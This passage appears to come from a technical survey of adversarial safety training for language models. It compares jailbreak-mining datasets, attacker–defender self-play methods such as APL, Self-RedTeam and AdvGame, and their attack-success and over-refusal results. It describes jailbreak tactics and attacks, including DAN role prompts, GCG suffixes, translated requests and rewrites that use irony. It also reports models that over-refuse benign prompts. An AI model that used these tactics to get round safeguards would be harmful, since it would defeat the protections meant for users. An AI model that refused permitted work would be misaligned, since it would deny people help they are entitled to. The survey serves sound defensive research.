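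Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, produce such lookalikes automatically. Their pipeline replaces the words that make a prompt harmful with typed placeholders, then fills the placeholders with harmful or harmless terms in up to 60 languages. Safety experts who spoke the languages agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the benign ones. They often rejected a benign label because a softened or fictional version still read as harmful. A pair that rewards full compliance with such a prompt could weaken the model's safety. Neuwinger and colleagues therefore mark some lookalikes as "bounded", meaning a useful answer must leave out certain details.

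### Checking that the attack worked

The judge should compare the response with the original request, because the wrapper can mislead the judge as well as the model. According to *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), HarmBench's classifier reads the plain request and the response to the attack, then decides whether the response supplies the harmful information requested.

Even a fairly accurate judge can mislabel much of a mined dataset when most attacks fail. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators on 93% of 200 responses. Suppose a judge is right 93% of the time on both harmful and safe responses, and 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful. The judge will flag 93 harmful responses and 63 safe ones, so about 40% of the attacks it counts as successful actually failed. If only 20 of the 1,000 are harmful, that share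 rises to nearly 80%. As the model becomes safer, a larger share of its mined pairs will therefore train it to avoid safe answers.

Jailbreaks may also lower the judge's accuracy. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) cites a finding by Schwinn and colleagues that judges of harmfulness can perform close to chance on the unusual inputs produced by red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Lyu and Rahmani's method makes the labels easier to inspect. A language model records attributes of the prompt and the response, such as whether the prompt asks for a procedure, and eight fixed rules turn these into a verdict. Under the rules, a fictional frame doesn't excuse a request for steps on a sensitive topic. However, the attribute for "substantive information" covers both harmful instructions and safe alternatives. A response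 that deflects to a safe alternative can therefore be labeled "harmful compliance" and become the rejected response in a preference pair, unless the model has first classified it as a refusal.

Older preference datasets don't avoid these problems. Kumar and colleagues checked two popular ones and found that 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF were unsafe, since the label meant only that a response was the safer of two. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, because annotators had often rejected them for being unhelpful. Training on such data may make a model less safe. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, a model fine-tuned on general instructions plus existing public safety data, including preferred responses from datasets of this kind, gave harmful answers to 66% of HarmBench's plain requests, compared with 59.1% for a model trained without safety data.

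### Which attempts to keep

Using only successful attacks produces few preference pairs when the model is already hard to break. Neuwinger and colleagues put harmful requests into jailbreak wrappers and recorded success rates of 31.8% against Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model, and below 0.1% against Qwen3.5-27B. At those rates, 10,000 attempts would produce about 3,200 rejected answers from Apertus and fewer than 10 from Qwen.

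The opposite problem arises when an attack nearly always succeeds. *Adaptive and Explicit safe* (2026) builds pairs for reasoning models by sampling four responses to each of 20,000 jailbreak prompts and scoring them with a reward function. It pairs the best and worst responses, keeping the prompt only if their scores differ enough. This guarantees a difference in quality, but it selects prompts to which the model responds inconsistently. If an attack succeeds on half of all samples, four samples include both a safe and a harmful answer 88% of the time. This falls to 19% at a success rate of 95%, and to 4% at 99%. The filter therefore tends to discard the most effective attacks, and the developer has to obtain safe answers to those another way.

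One way to get a refusal for a jailbreak prompt is to reuse the refusal to the same request without the jailbreak. WildJailbreak does this, and it also keeps attacks without testing whether they succeed against any particular model.

### WildJailbreak as training data

*WildTeaming at Scale* built WildJailbreak mainly for training. The paper started from two public logs of chatbot conversations and kept about 16,850 user prompts that a moderation tool had flagged and that elicited harmful answers from Tulu2-7B, a lightly safety-trained model. GPT-4 then identified the jailbreak tactics in each prompt, such as opening with a content warning or hiding the harm in humour. Removing duplicates left about 5,700 distinct tactics. To create each new attack, a language model rewrote a plain harmful request using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. Filters removed rewrites that had lost the harmful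 intent.

The dataset contains about 262,000 prompts, each with one response: 50,050 plain harmful requests, 50,050 plain benign ones, 82,728 harmful jailbreaks and 78,706 benign prompts in the style of jailbreaks. It is a supervised dataset with no rejected responses, so building preference pairs from it requires adding them.

The next table shows results for Llama-2-7B after supervised training on 300,000 general examples and different parts of WildJailbreak. The first three result columns are attack success rates in percent. "DAN" refers to human-written jailbreaks from a separate collection, Do Anything Now. The last column is the percentage of WildJailbreak's benign jailbreak-style prompts that the model refused.

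| WildJailbreak data | HarmBench, plain requests | DAN | WildJailbreak | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| All four parts | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Plain prompts only | 1.9 | 43.7 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreak-style prompts only | 20.8 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Harmful jailbreaks only | 32.1 | 44.3 | 1.0 | 54.8 |

Training on jailbreaks didn't fully replace training on plain requests. The benign lookalikes prevented over-refusal, as expected, but they also came with much better resistance to DAN, which succeeded 16% of the time with them and 44.3% without. A plausible explanation is that a model trained only on harmful jailbreaks learns to refuse WildJailbreak's characteristic style, so it would refuse harmless prompts in that style and miss harmful prompts in another. The run without lookalikes presumably also used less safety data, which may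 account for part of the difference. These results concern the choice of prompts and come from supervised training rather than a preference loss.

The attack method affects how varied a mined set is. In tests on Vicuna-7B, another open model, AutoDAN found a successful attack for 89.3% of requests but almost never found a second, distinct one. PAIR found several distinct attacks more often, and combining WildJailbreak's tactics worked better still. Near-copies of one attack probably add little to training. In a test on general preference data, *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that average performance stayed about the same when a dataset was expanded from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by forming more pairs from the same prompts, whereas adding new prompts helped.

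### Who writes the two answers

When a model seldom fails, developers can take harmful answers from a weaker model, or safe ones from a stronger model. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects safety. They applied DPO to six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the same 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset each time and changing only how they obtained the two responses. GPT-4o then scored the models' responses to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. The table shows the percentage of responses that received the worst harmfulness score, with the average and range across the six models.

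| Chosen response | Rejected response | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the trained model's own | Worst of the trained model's own | 14.3 | 1–29 |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 22.2 | 4–39 |
| Best from a pool of 6 similar-sized models | Worst from the same pool | 28.3 | 3–45 |
| GPT-4o's | The trained model's own | 53.8 | 30–66 |
| A larger open model's | The trained model's own | 54.8 | 33–69 |

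A reward model picked the best and worst responses in the first three rows, but in the last two the label depended only on which model wrote the response. Nobody checked whether the trained model's response was worse, so some pairs may have contrasted two refusals and taught the model only to write like GPT-4o. The large gap between the top and bottom rows therefore combines the effects of authorship and labelling. The first three rows give a fairer comparison, and they show a real but smaller advantage for self-written answers. On the two Mistral models, results with the trained model's own pairs and with pairs from the 11-model pool differed by only two or three requests out of 100.

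*More is Less* also reports a measure that gives a different ranking, counting any response without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack. By this measure, pairs from the 11-model pool did better than self-written ones on five of the six models and equally well on the sixth. GPT-4o's harmfulness score is probably more meaningful, since a safe deflection may contain no refusal phrase, but the advantage of self-written pairs still depends on the judge. The test requests were also plain, although the researchers call them jailbreaks, so the experiment doesn't directly test disguised requests.

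Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can lower the DPO loss by distinguishing who wrote each response. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses nearly perfectly. DPO rewards a larger margin between chosen and rejected responses, however the model achieves it. If every chosen response has GPT-4o's tone and every rejected one has the model's own, the model can widen the margin by changing its tone, without learning which requests are dangerous.

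Removing obvious differences in style did not substantially lower the attack success rate. The rate was 51% in a run where the rejected answers came from the trained model and the chosen ones from the original dataset. It was 49% after the researchers matched the average length of the chosen and rejected answers, 60% after they removed formatting artefacts, and 53% after they matched relevance to the prompt. Either the model uses subtler cues or style isn't the main cause. Across all the datasets, safety was best when the classifier could distinguish chosen from rejected answers moderately well. When it could barely distinguish them, the pairs seemed to differ little in safety.

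Separable pairs are common. As a baseline for another method, *QA-LIGN* (2025) uses answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as chosen and answers from an uncensored variant of the same model as rejected. The uncensored variant reliably produces harmful text, and the two models probably write more alike than GPT-4o and a small open model do, but which model wrote an answer still predicts its label in every pair. *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment (ALKALI)* (2025) used Claude to rewrite the unsafe answers in its pairs. DPO on these pairs lowered the attack success rate only from 67.4% to 63.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 65.1% to 61.7% on a DeepSeek model. The paper attributes the weak result to safe and unsafe answers lying close together in the model's internal representation. Claude's rewriting is an equally possible cause, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

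With help, a model can write its own safe answers even to attacks it doesn't resist unaided. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared refusals written by people with refusals they got from the model by changing its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. They chose the model's own refusals because the model assigned very low probability to the human-written ones, and training on those made it refuse more often and forget other skills. They give no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. The same technique could supply safe answers to attacks that succeed nearly every time.

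Even if the model writes both responses, a stock refusal differs from a harmful response in its first few words. A deflection can be closer to the harmful response in length, format and tone. In the novel example, the chosen and rejected responses would both be scenes with the same characters, differing mainly in whether they include the instructions. This is a good argument for using deflections as chosen responses, but none of the experiments above tests it on mined jailbreaks.

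### The order of training

Most DPO runs present pairs in random order. Kumar and colleagues instead tried moving from easy pairs to hard ones, while leaving the DPO loss unchanged. They define the difficulty of a pair by letting the untrained model answer the prompt and comparing its response ŷ with the two stored ones:

difficulty margin = cos(ŷ, y⁺) − cos(ŷ, y⁻)

Here cos is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the texts. A high value means the model's answer already resembles the safe response, so the pair is easy.

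Their method, Staged-Competence, divides the pairs into three groups of increasing difficulty and trains on each in turn. Within each group, it draws examples from a pool that starts with the easiest pairs and grows quickly at first, then more slowly. After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference model. Updates weaken as the DPO margin grows, and changing the reference restores their strength by resetting the margin to zero. It also allows the model to move further from the original than a single fixed reference would.

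The experiments used versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose safety training others had removed. The pairs came from the two datasets described earlier, with wrong labels removed, and were not mined jailbreaks. The table shows harmful response rates in percent, averaged over the three models. The plain requests come from three test sets.

| Training | Plain harmful requests | Prefilling | GCG |
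|---|---|---|---|
| DPO in random order | 23.5 | 45.3 | 23.9 |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 19.3 | 40.8 | 18.9 |
| Growing pool | 13.9 | 33.2 | 14.6 |
| Three stages with new references, random order within each | 19.1 | 34.9 | 19.4 |
| Staged-Competence | 9.9 | 22.6 | 8.8 |

The full method had the lowest rate for every model and test in the table, and each result is an average over three training runs. Ordering alone explains only a small part of the gain. The growing pool did much better than a fixed order, but it also shows the model easy pairs more often, and this extra weight may account for part of the improvement. The GCG attack was fixed, since the researchers optimized its suffixes on versions of the models that still had their safety training.

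Applying this curriculum to mined jailbreaks may be harder. If the rejected answer is the model's own response to the attacked prompt, a fresh response will often resemble it closely, so most pairs will count as hard. Difficulty scores would then vary much less between pairs.

### What developers have documented

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is an early example from a large developer. Meta added adversarial and "borderline" examples to its DPO preference data. The borderline prompts are similar to the adversarial ones and help the model learn the difference. Meta ran experiments to find the ratio of adversarial, borderline and ordinary helpfulness examples that best balanced harmful answers against false refusals.

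Reports from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its training data, show safety becoming more explicit in its preference data over time. In *Tulu 3*, a GPT-4o judge rated responses for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not safety. A fluent harmful answer to a harmful prompt could therefore score higher than a refusal. Ai2's later preference data for OLMo 2 1B contained 378,301 pairs. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), none of the sources for these pairs is labelled as safety data, although some pairs reuse safety prompts from the supervised stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) explicitly lists safety data, with 12,431 prompts from WildJailbreak and 2,203 from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model shouldn't simply fulfil. The supervised stage used about four times as many WildJailbreak prompts.

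Olmo 3's preference data build on a "delta-learning" heuristic, which takes the chosen response from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model. For most skills, the stronger model's answer is usually better, but on a jailbreak it may be a more competent harmful answer. A developer who applies this heuristic to safety prompts therefore also needs to check that the chosen response isn't harmful.

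NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) comes closest to the pipeline described above, though it uses the pairs to train a reward model. For harmful prompts, NVIDIA obtained rejected answers by applying jailbreak templates, or by prompting models directly and using a moderation classifier to find harmful outputs. For safe prompts, it used refusal templates to produce over-refusals as the rejected answers. Five open models generated both the chosen and the rejected candidates, and NVIDIA picked one of each at random. Because the same five models wrote both, authorship is a weaker cue to which answer was chosen than it would be if each side had a fixed author. However, if the stored prompt leaves out the jailbreak template, these pairs don't train the reward model to score answers to disguised requests.

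### Why a mined set goes out of date

A mined dataset reflects the failures of a particular model at a particular time. WildJailbreak's tactics, for example, come from prompts that defeated Tulu2-7B. Once a newer model has learned to refuse those prompts, further training on them teaches it little about the attacks that still work.

The set may not suit even another model of the same age. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* finds that models trained on the same data with the same recipe have different weaknesses when their random seeds differ. Jailbreaks mined from one model can therefore miss weaknesses in another. The rejected answers also fit the second model less well. Ai2 sampled OLMo 2's pairs to suit its own model, so any other model trained on them learns partly from another model's responses.

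A set can also miss a whole type of attack. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, a later model in the Olmo 3 line, gave no harmful answers to 200 HarmBench requests in English, but it gave harmful answers to translations of the same requests 13.7% of the time. A developer who looked for harmful answers using only the English requests would have found none to train on. To keep the pairs current, developers have to attack each new version of the model again. Methods that train an attacker alongside the defender do this throughout training.

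## Training an attacker alongside the defender

A model that writes jailbreaks can learn from preference pairs just as the defender does. It receives a harmful request and proposes several rewrites. The rewrites that work best and worst against the current defender, according to a score or a judge, form a pair. In the attacker's DPO loss, the harmful request is the prompt and the two rewrites are the responses. Each update makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like the more effective one.

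The attacker carries out the inner search of the minimax formula. GCG restarts this search for every request, but a trained attacker can write a new attack in one pass because its weights retain what worked on earlier requests. The defender also keeps changing, so an attack that works early in training may fail later.

### How APL scores a rewrite

Adversarial Preference Learning (APL), from Wang and colleagues, takes its requests from HH-RLHF, where each conversation already comes with a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The score of a rewrite x′ is

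R(x′) = log( π(y⁻ | x′) / π(y⁺ | x′) ) − α · log( π₀(y⁻ | x′) / π₀(y⁺ | x′) )

The first logarithm measures how strongly the defender π favours the rejected response given the rewrite. The second measures the same for the reference model π₀, and α sets how much of it to subtract. The score needs no judge, because both responses already exist and the two models only have to compute the responses' probabilities.

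At α = 1, one can regroup the four probabilities by response instead of by model:

R(x′) = −[ log( π(y⁺ | x′) / π₀(y⁺ | x′) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x′) / π₀(y⁻ | x′) ) ] = −m′

Here m′ is the defender's DPO margin, computed with the reference model conditioned on the attacked prompt. The DPO loss −log σ(βm′) rises as the margin falls, so the rewrite with the highest score also has the highest loss. At this setting, the attacker therefore maximizes the same loss that the defender minimizes, but only over the rewrites it samples.

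The attacker and defender both start as copies of the reference model and train for 30 iterations. In each iteration, the attacker generates eight rewrites of the last user message in each of 1,024 conversations. The highest- and lowest-scoring rewrites of each message form the attacker's preference pair. The defender trains on the highest-scoring rewrite, with the stored responses as its preference pair. Both models take eight DPO steps before the next iteration.

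### Why the exact minimax score did worst

Wang and colleagues tried six values of α on Mistral-7B-Instruct. For each value, GPT-4o compared the trained and original models' responses to 60 test prompts and picked the more harmless response in each pair.

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (%) | 75.00 | 71.67 | 83.33 | 71.67 | 73.33 | 65.00 |

The setting that matches the minimax formula performed worst. One likely reason is that the defender and the reference model start out identical, so at α = 1 every rewrite scores exactly zero and the attacker's first set of winners and losers is arbitrary.

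Later in training, α = 1 rewards prompts on which the defender has become worse than the reference model, whether or not those prompts work as jailbreaks. Suppose that on rewrite A, the reference model favours the harmful answer over the refusal by 18 units of log-probability, and the defender favours it by 15. On rewrite B, the reference model favours the refusal by 4 and the defender favours it by 2. Only A is a working jailbreak, but at α = 1 it scores 15 − 18 = −3, while B scores higher, at −2 + 4 = 2. At α = 0.2, A scores 11.4 and B scores −1.2, so the working jailbreak gets the higher score.

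The evidence for α = 0.2 in particular is thin. Win rates of 83.33% and 65.00% are 50 and 39 prompts out of 60. These are the best and worst of six settings, so the 11-prompt gap is weaker evidence than it appears, though it would be fairly good evidence if the two settings had been chosen in advance. The neighbouring values of 0.1 and 0.4 both won on 43 prompts, which looks more like noise than a peak at 0.2. A score based on SimPO, a preference loss with no reference model, also won on 50. Subtracting the reference model's whole preference probably does harm, but the results don't show that subtracting a fifth of it is better than subtracting none.

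Whatever the value of α, a rewrite can also score well by changing the subject to one that y⁻ happens to fit better. The attacker is told to turn the user's message into "a more harmful one", but the stored responses answer the original message, and the algorithm doesn't check that the rewrite still makes the same request. In addition, y⁻ is not always harmful. Most of the rejected responses that Kumar and colleagues checked in HH-RLHF were safe. If the same holds for the part of the dataset that APL uses, a high score often means only that the defender favours the rejected one of two safe answers.

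### Attack success after APL

The table shows attack success rates in percent on HarmBench requests. In the zero-shot attack, another language model rewrites the request. In the few-shot attack, it does so after receiving five examples of successful attacks. "Fixed attacker" is a version of APL in which the attacker rewrites requests but is never trained.

| Model | Training | Direct requests | Zero-shot | Few-shot | GCG |
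|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | none | 56.25 | 46.25 | 43.75 | 67.50 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 32.50 | 33.00 | 33.75 | 58.75 |
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 33.75 | 27.50 | 40.00 | 53.75 |
| Mistral-7B | APL, fixed attacker | 31.25 | 30.50 | 37.50 | 55.00 |
| Mistral-7B | APL | 11.25 | 16.00 | 23.75 | 41.25 |
| Llama-3-8B | none | 7.50 | 14.00 | 17.50 | 16.25 |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 6.25 | 11.75 | 15.00 | 16.25 |
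| Llama-3-8B | APL, fixed attacker | 6.25 | 12.75 | 13.75 | 13.75 |
| Llama-3-8B | APL | 6.25 | 11.00 | 6.25 | 13.75 |

On Mistral, APL had the lowest rate against all four attacks. With a fixed attacker, it did about as well as DPO on the unmodified prompts, so nearly all of its advantage came from training the attacker. Wang and colleagues' examples suggest that training helped because the attacker learned to use irony and presupposition, for instance by taking for granted that a crime was justified. The untrained attacker mostly restated the user's message more bluntly.

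The comparison with plain DPO isn't entirely fair, because the DPO run used β = 0.1 and the best APL run used 0.01 for the defender. Wang and colleagues found that lowering the defender's β made APL's responses more harmless, but they didn't report DPO at 0.01. The fixed-attacker run also used 0.01, so it is the better baseline.

After APL training, Mistral still answered 41.25% of requests under GCG. APL's attacker writes readable sentences, so the defender never saw meaningless suffixes like GCG's in training. On Llama-3-8B, which was already much safer, the gains were small except against the few-shot attack, whose success rate fell from 17.50% to 6.25%. The table's rates for direct requests and GCG are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests a test of 80 requests. APL would then have stopped one more direct request and two more GCG attacks on Llama.

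### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the same weights for attacker and defender, with a different instruction for each role. Their method, Self-RedTeam, trains with reinforcement learning on numerical rewards and builds no preference pairs, so it is related to the preference methods but isn't one of them. But it comes with the most explicit theoretical claim about this kind of training, and it is the main baseline for AdvGame.

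A round begins with a plain request from WildJailbreak, either harmful or harmless. The model first plays the attacker, reasoning privately and then rewriting the request. It then plays the defender, which sees only the rewrite, reasons privately and answers. A classifier called WildGuard labels whether the rewrite is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gets one reward for a harmless answer and another for refusing harmful rewrites and answering harmless ones. The attacker gets the same amounts with the sign reversed, so this part of the game is zero-sum.

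The game includes harmless requests because a defender that received only harmful ones could win every round by refusing. Two further rewards are not zero-sum. Both roles are rewarded for following the required format, and the attacker is also rewarded for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless. Liu and colleagues also rescale the rewards separately for each role, and report that a single model could not otherwise learn well from two opposite signals.

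### The safety theorem and its premises

Liu and colleagues analyze an idealized version of their game in which an unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1, with 0 for a bare refusal. They prove that the defender responds safely to every prompt at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt. An attacker that always sent this prompt would hold the average score at −1, the lowest possible. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the average score at equilibrium is also −1. But a defender that refused everything would score at least 0 against the same attacker. The equilibrium defender could therefore gain by switching, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

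In the theorem, "safe" means only that the reward model gives an answer a score of at least 0. If the reward model mistakes some harmful answers for safe ones, the defender can still give those answers at equilibrium.

The proof also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt, including the only one on which the defender fails. The trained attacker is a language model whose rewards depend on faithful rewrites, and a KL penalty keeps it near its starting point. It will almost never produce strings of meaningless characters like those GCG finds, so training doesn't penalize a defender that fails on them.

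Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training reaches one. Sharing weights is another obstacle, because an equilibrium is defined by changing one player while the other stays fixed, and an update to a shared network changes both roles at once.

The argument also assumes, less obviously, that the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt. Language models sample their responses, so the argument shows only that their average score on each prompt is at least 0. If helpful safe answers score 1 and unsafe answers score -1, a defender that answers a certain prompt unsafely 40% of the time averages 0.2 on it. An attacker with another prompt on which the defender's average score is 0 gains nothing by sending this one, so the game can be at equilibrium even though the defender still answers this prompt unsafely 40% of the time.

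The extension to the game used in training also has a gap. Liu and colleagues treat the extra rewards as constraints: valid attackers must remain able to write harmless prompts, and valid defenders must not refuse harmless ones. They state that the theorem then applies unchanged. But the proof depends on comparing the equilibrium defender with one that refuses everything, which the constraint on defenders rules out. One could repair the argument by using a defender that refuses harmful prompts and safely answers harmless ones, but that defender would have to tell them apart from the wording alone, which jailbreaks make difficult.

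The measured results fall far short of the theorem's endpoint. On Qwen2.5-14B, Self-RedTeam lowered PAIR's success rate from 21.8% to 10.8% and AutoDAN's from 17.0% to 10.5%. Against X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack in which one model plans a series of innocent-looking questions, it lowered the rate only from 76% to 66%. Training used single exchanges, so it included no multi-turn attacks.

There is better evidence for training the attacker and defender together. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. An attacker can keep exploiting one weakness in a frozen model, but it has to find others if the defender learns to repair that weakness.

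The defender also did better with self-play on some tests. When Qwen2.5-14B was trained with an added supervised loss on ordinary conversations, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 37.2% of the time after self-play and 50.5% after defender-only training. For DAN prompts, the rates were almost equal, at 10.6% and 10.4%. Liu and colleagues describe the defender-only run as training on static attacks, but the training prompts they list are plain requests. The comparison may therefore be between training with attacks and training without them, rather than between changing attacks and fixed ones.

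### Separate models in AdvGame

Paulus and colleagues argue that the attacker and defender should not share weights, because a model that can write harmful attacks under the right instruction is unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, trains an attacker ρ and a defender π as separate models and returns to preference pairs. Because the models are separate, they could also work around Llama-3.1-8B's refusal to write attacks by using a version with its refusals removed as the attacker and the ordinary version as the defender.

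Each training step starts from a seed query s with a known class c, harmful or benign. The attacker receives both and produces two rewrites. A faithfulness judge checks whether each rewrite keeps the seed's intent. The defender receives a faithful rewrite x′, without the seed or its class, and generates two responses. A second judge labels the better response y⁺ and the other y⁻. The defender minimizes the DPO loss −log σ(βm′), where the reference model is also conditioned on x′, as in APL.

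A third comparison decides which rewrite was the better attack. The winner becomes x⁺, the loser becomes x⁻, and the attacker minimizes the same loss with its own reference model ρ₀:

L(attacker) = −log σ( β · [ log( ρ(x⁺ | c, s) / ρ₀(x⁺ | c, s) ) − log( ρ(x⁻ | c, s) / ρ₀(x⁻ | c, s) ) ] )

If only one rewrite is faithful, it wins automatically. If neither is, the step skips the seed. These rules close the loophole in APL, where an attacker could score well by changing the subject. When both rewrites are faithful, the judge compares the defender's better response to each one, so the attacker trains against a slightly stronger defender than the current one. Paulus and colleagues found that this produced a slightly better defender than the alternative.

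Another difference from APL is that the defender writes both of its responses during training. Both responses therefore always answer the attacked prompt and reflect what the current model would do. However, a very effective jailbreak may elicit two harmful responses, and the "chosen" one is then only the less harmful of the two.

### Why the attacker's rewards are swapped, not negated

If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, as in a zero-sum game, the attacker could win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish. On a harmful seed, the defender's judge ranks better deflections higher, so a negated judge would rank worse ones higher, and gibberish is a very poor deflection. Getting gibberish from the defender is much easier than getting real instructions, and it teaches the defender little about safety.

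AdvGame instead swaps the two standards between the players.

| Seed | The defender's judge prefers | The attacker's judge prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | the better deflection | the rewrite that obtained more compliance |
| Benign | the more compliant response | the rewrite that obtained a better deflection |

Gibberish does badly by either standard, so it no longer helps the attacker. The attacker benefits instead from rewriting a harmful request to look benign or a benign one to look harmful. Because the players' rewards no longer add up to zero, Paulus and colleagues call the game non-zero-sum.

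The severity of the gibberish problem depends on the judge. Under Self-RedTeam's rewards, a defender that gave a nonsensical answer to a harmful request would lose the reward for refusing but keep the reward for harmlessness, so the attacker would win only in part. Paulus and colleagues argue that negated rewards would not lead to a robust defender, but none of their ablations tests this. The argument for swapping is convincing in theory, but nobody has measured how much the change contributes.

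### What the AdvGame equilibrium implies

Paulus and colleagues show that their game has a unique Nash equilibrium when both models are tabular, meaning that each has a separate, freely adjustable distribution over responses for every prompt. The defender's problem then splits into one independent problem per prompt, and the best way to answer a prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it. The defender's optimum is therefore the same for every attacker.

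This makes the attacker unnecessary in theory. A tabular defender that trained for long enough on every prompt, in any proportions, would reach the same optimum. A real model has limited weights, shared across all prompts, and a limited number of updates. Learning to deflect one jailbreak changes its answers to others, for better or worse, and it never trains on most prompts. The attacker matters because it determines which prompts the defender trains on. The equilibrium result therefore doesn't explain why training the attacker should help, and it guarantees nothing about prompts the attacker doesn't generate.

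The derivation's result that the best response doesn't depend on the attacker also assumes that the defender knows the prompt's seed and the seed's class. Paulus and colleagues note that the real defender has to infer both from the wording. For example, the attacker might write a question about how burglars open a certain lock as a rewrite of a harmful seed about burglary or of a benign one about choosing a lock. If the question comes mostly from harmful seeds, deflecting gets a higher average reward, and if it comes mostly from benign seeds, answering does. The best response for a defender that sees only the prompt therefore depends on how often the attacker produces that prompt from each kind of seed.

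Unlike Liu and colleagues, Paulus and colleagues don't claim that the defender is safe at equilibrium. The KL penalty leaves every response some probability, but the optimum can still strongly favour safety. If a judge following the Bradley-Terry model prefers the deflection 99% of the time, the rewards differ by 4.6. With β = 0.1, the optimal defender then favours the deflection by 46 units more than the reference model does, which would easily reverse the 18-unit preference for the harmful answer in rewrite A above.

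### Results on fixed and adaptive attacks

AdvGame's training seeds were plain requests from WildJailbreak, so the attacker generated every jailbreak used in training. The table shows attack success rates in percent. In the table, HarmBench, WildJailbreak and DAN are fixed sets of jailbreaks, and those in the HarmBench set were made earlier against other models. PAIR, TAP and GCG are adaptive attacks that Paulus and colleagues ran directly against each trained model.

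| Model | Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 25.0 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 42.5 | 49.0 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 32.3 | 23.7 | 34.5 | 25.3 |
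| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 42.0 | 9.1 | 12.8 | 24.4 |

The results for PAIR and TAP are the most impressive, because these attacks adapt to the defended model and still succeed on only 7% to 13% of requests. They are also the attacks most like AdvGame's own attacker, since all three use a language model to write readable prompts. GCG still succeeded on about 25% of requests on both models, and on Qwen AdvGame resisted it no better than Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues expected this, and they restrict the defence to natural language and suggest filtering out unreadable prompts by other means.

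The two methods weren't compared on equal terms. AdvGame used 16 H200 GPUs for up to 48 hours and, on Qwen, a judge with 32 billion parameters. Self-RedTeam used four H200s for two to four hours and a classifier with 7 billion parameters. The two teams also measured different PAIR success rates for Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and colleagues report a drop from 30.5% to 18.5%, while the table shows a drop from 45.0% to 37.2%, so rates from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

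AdvGame also has a version with the IPO loss, which did about as well on Qwen (8.4% under PAIR and 30.0% under GCG). This is surprising because IPO's small target margin (5 at β = 0.1) is a handicap when the reference model reads the attacked prompt. A possible explanation is that the printed loss multiplies the margin by β before comparing it with 1/(2β), which raises the target from 5 to 50. The derivation doesn't include this extra β, so it isn't clear which form of the loss produced the results.

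### The weak result on DAN prompts

AdvGame did little to protect Llama against DAN prompts, which people wrote to make chatbots act as a character with no rules. The prompts' success rate fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%. Three other defences did far better on the same test when applied to the closely related Llama-3-8B. The success rate was 0% with one of them, latent adversarial training, and 1% with another, circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal representations when it starts to produce harmful text.

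The third, LifelongSA, had a rate of 0.67% and is the most interesting comparison because it also trains separate attacker and defender models. It updates them in turns, using supervised fine-tuning on filtered outputs instead of preference pairs. It had lower attack success rates than AdvGame on all the harmful test sets, but its general ability also fell the most. These results show that this kind of training can achieve low attack success without a preference loss. They don't show that the supervised loss is better at stopping attacks, because the starting models differ slightly and the methods differ in many ways.

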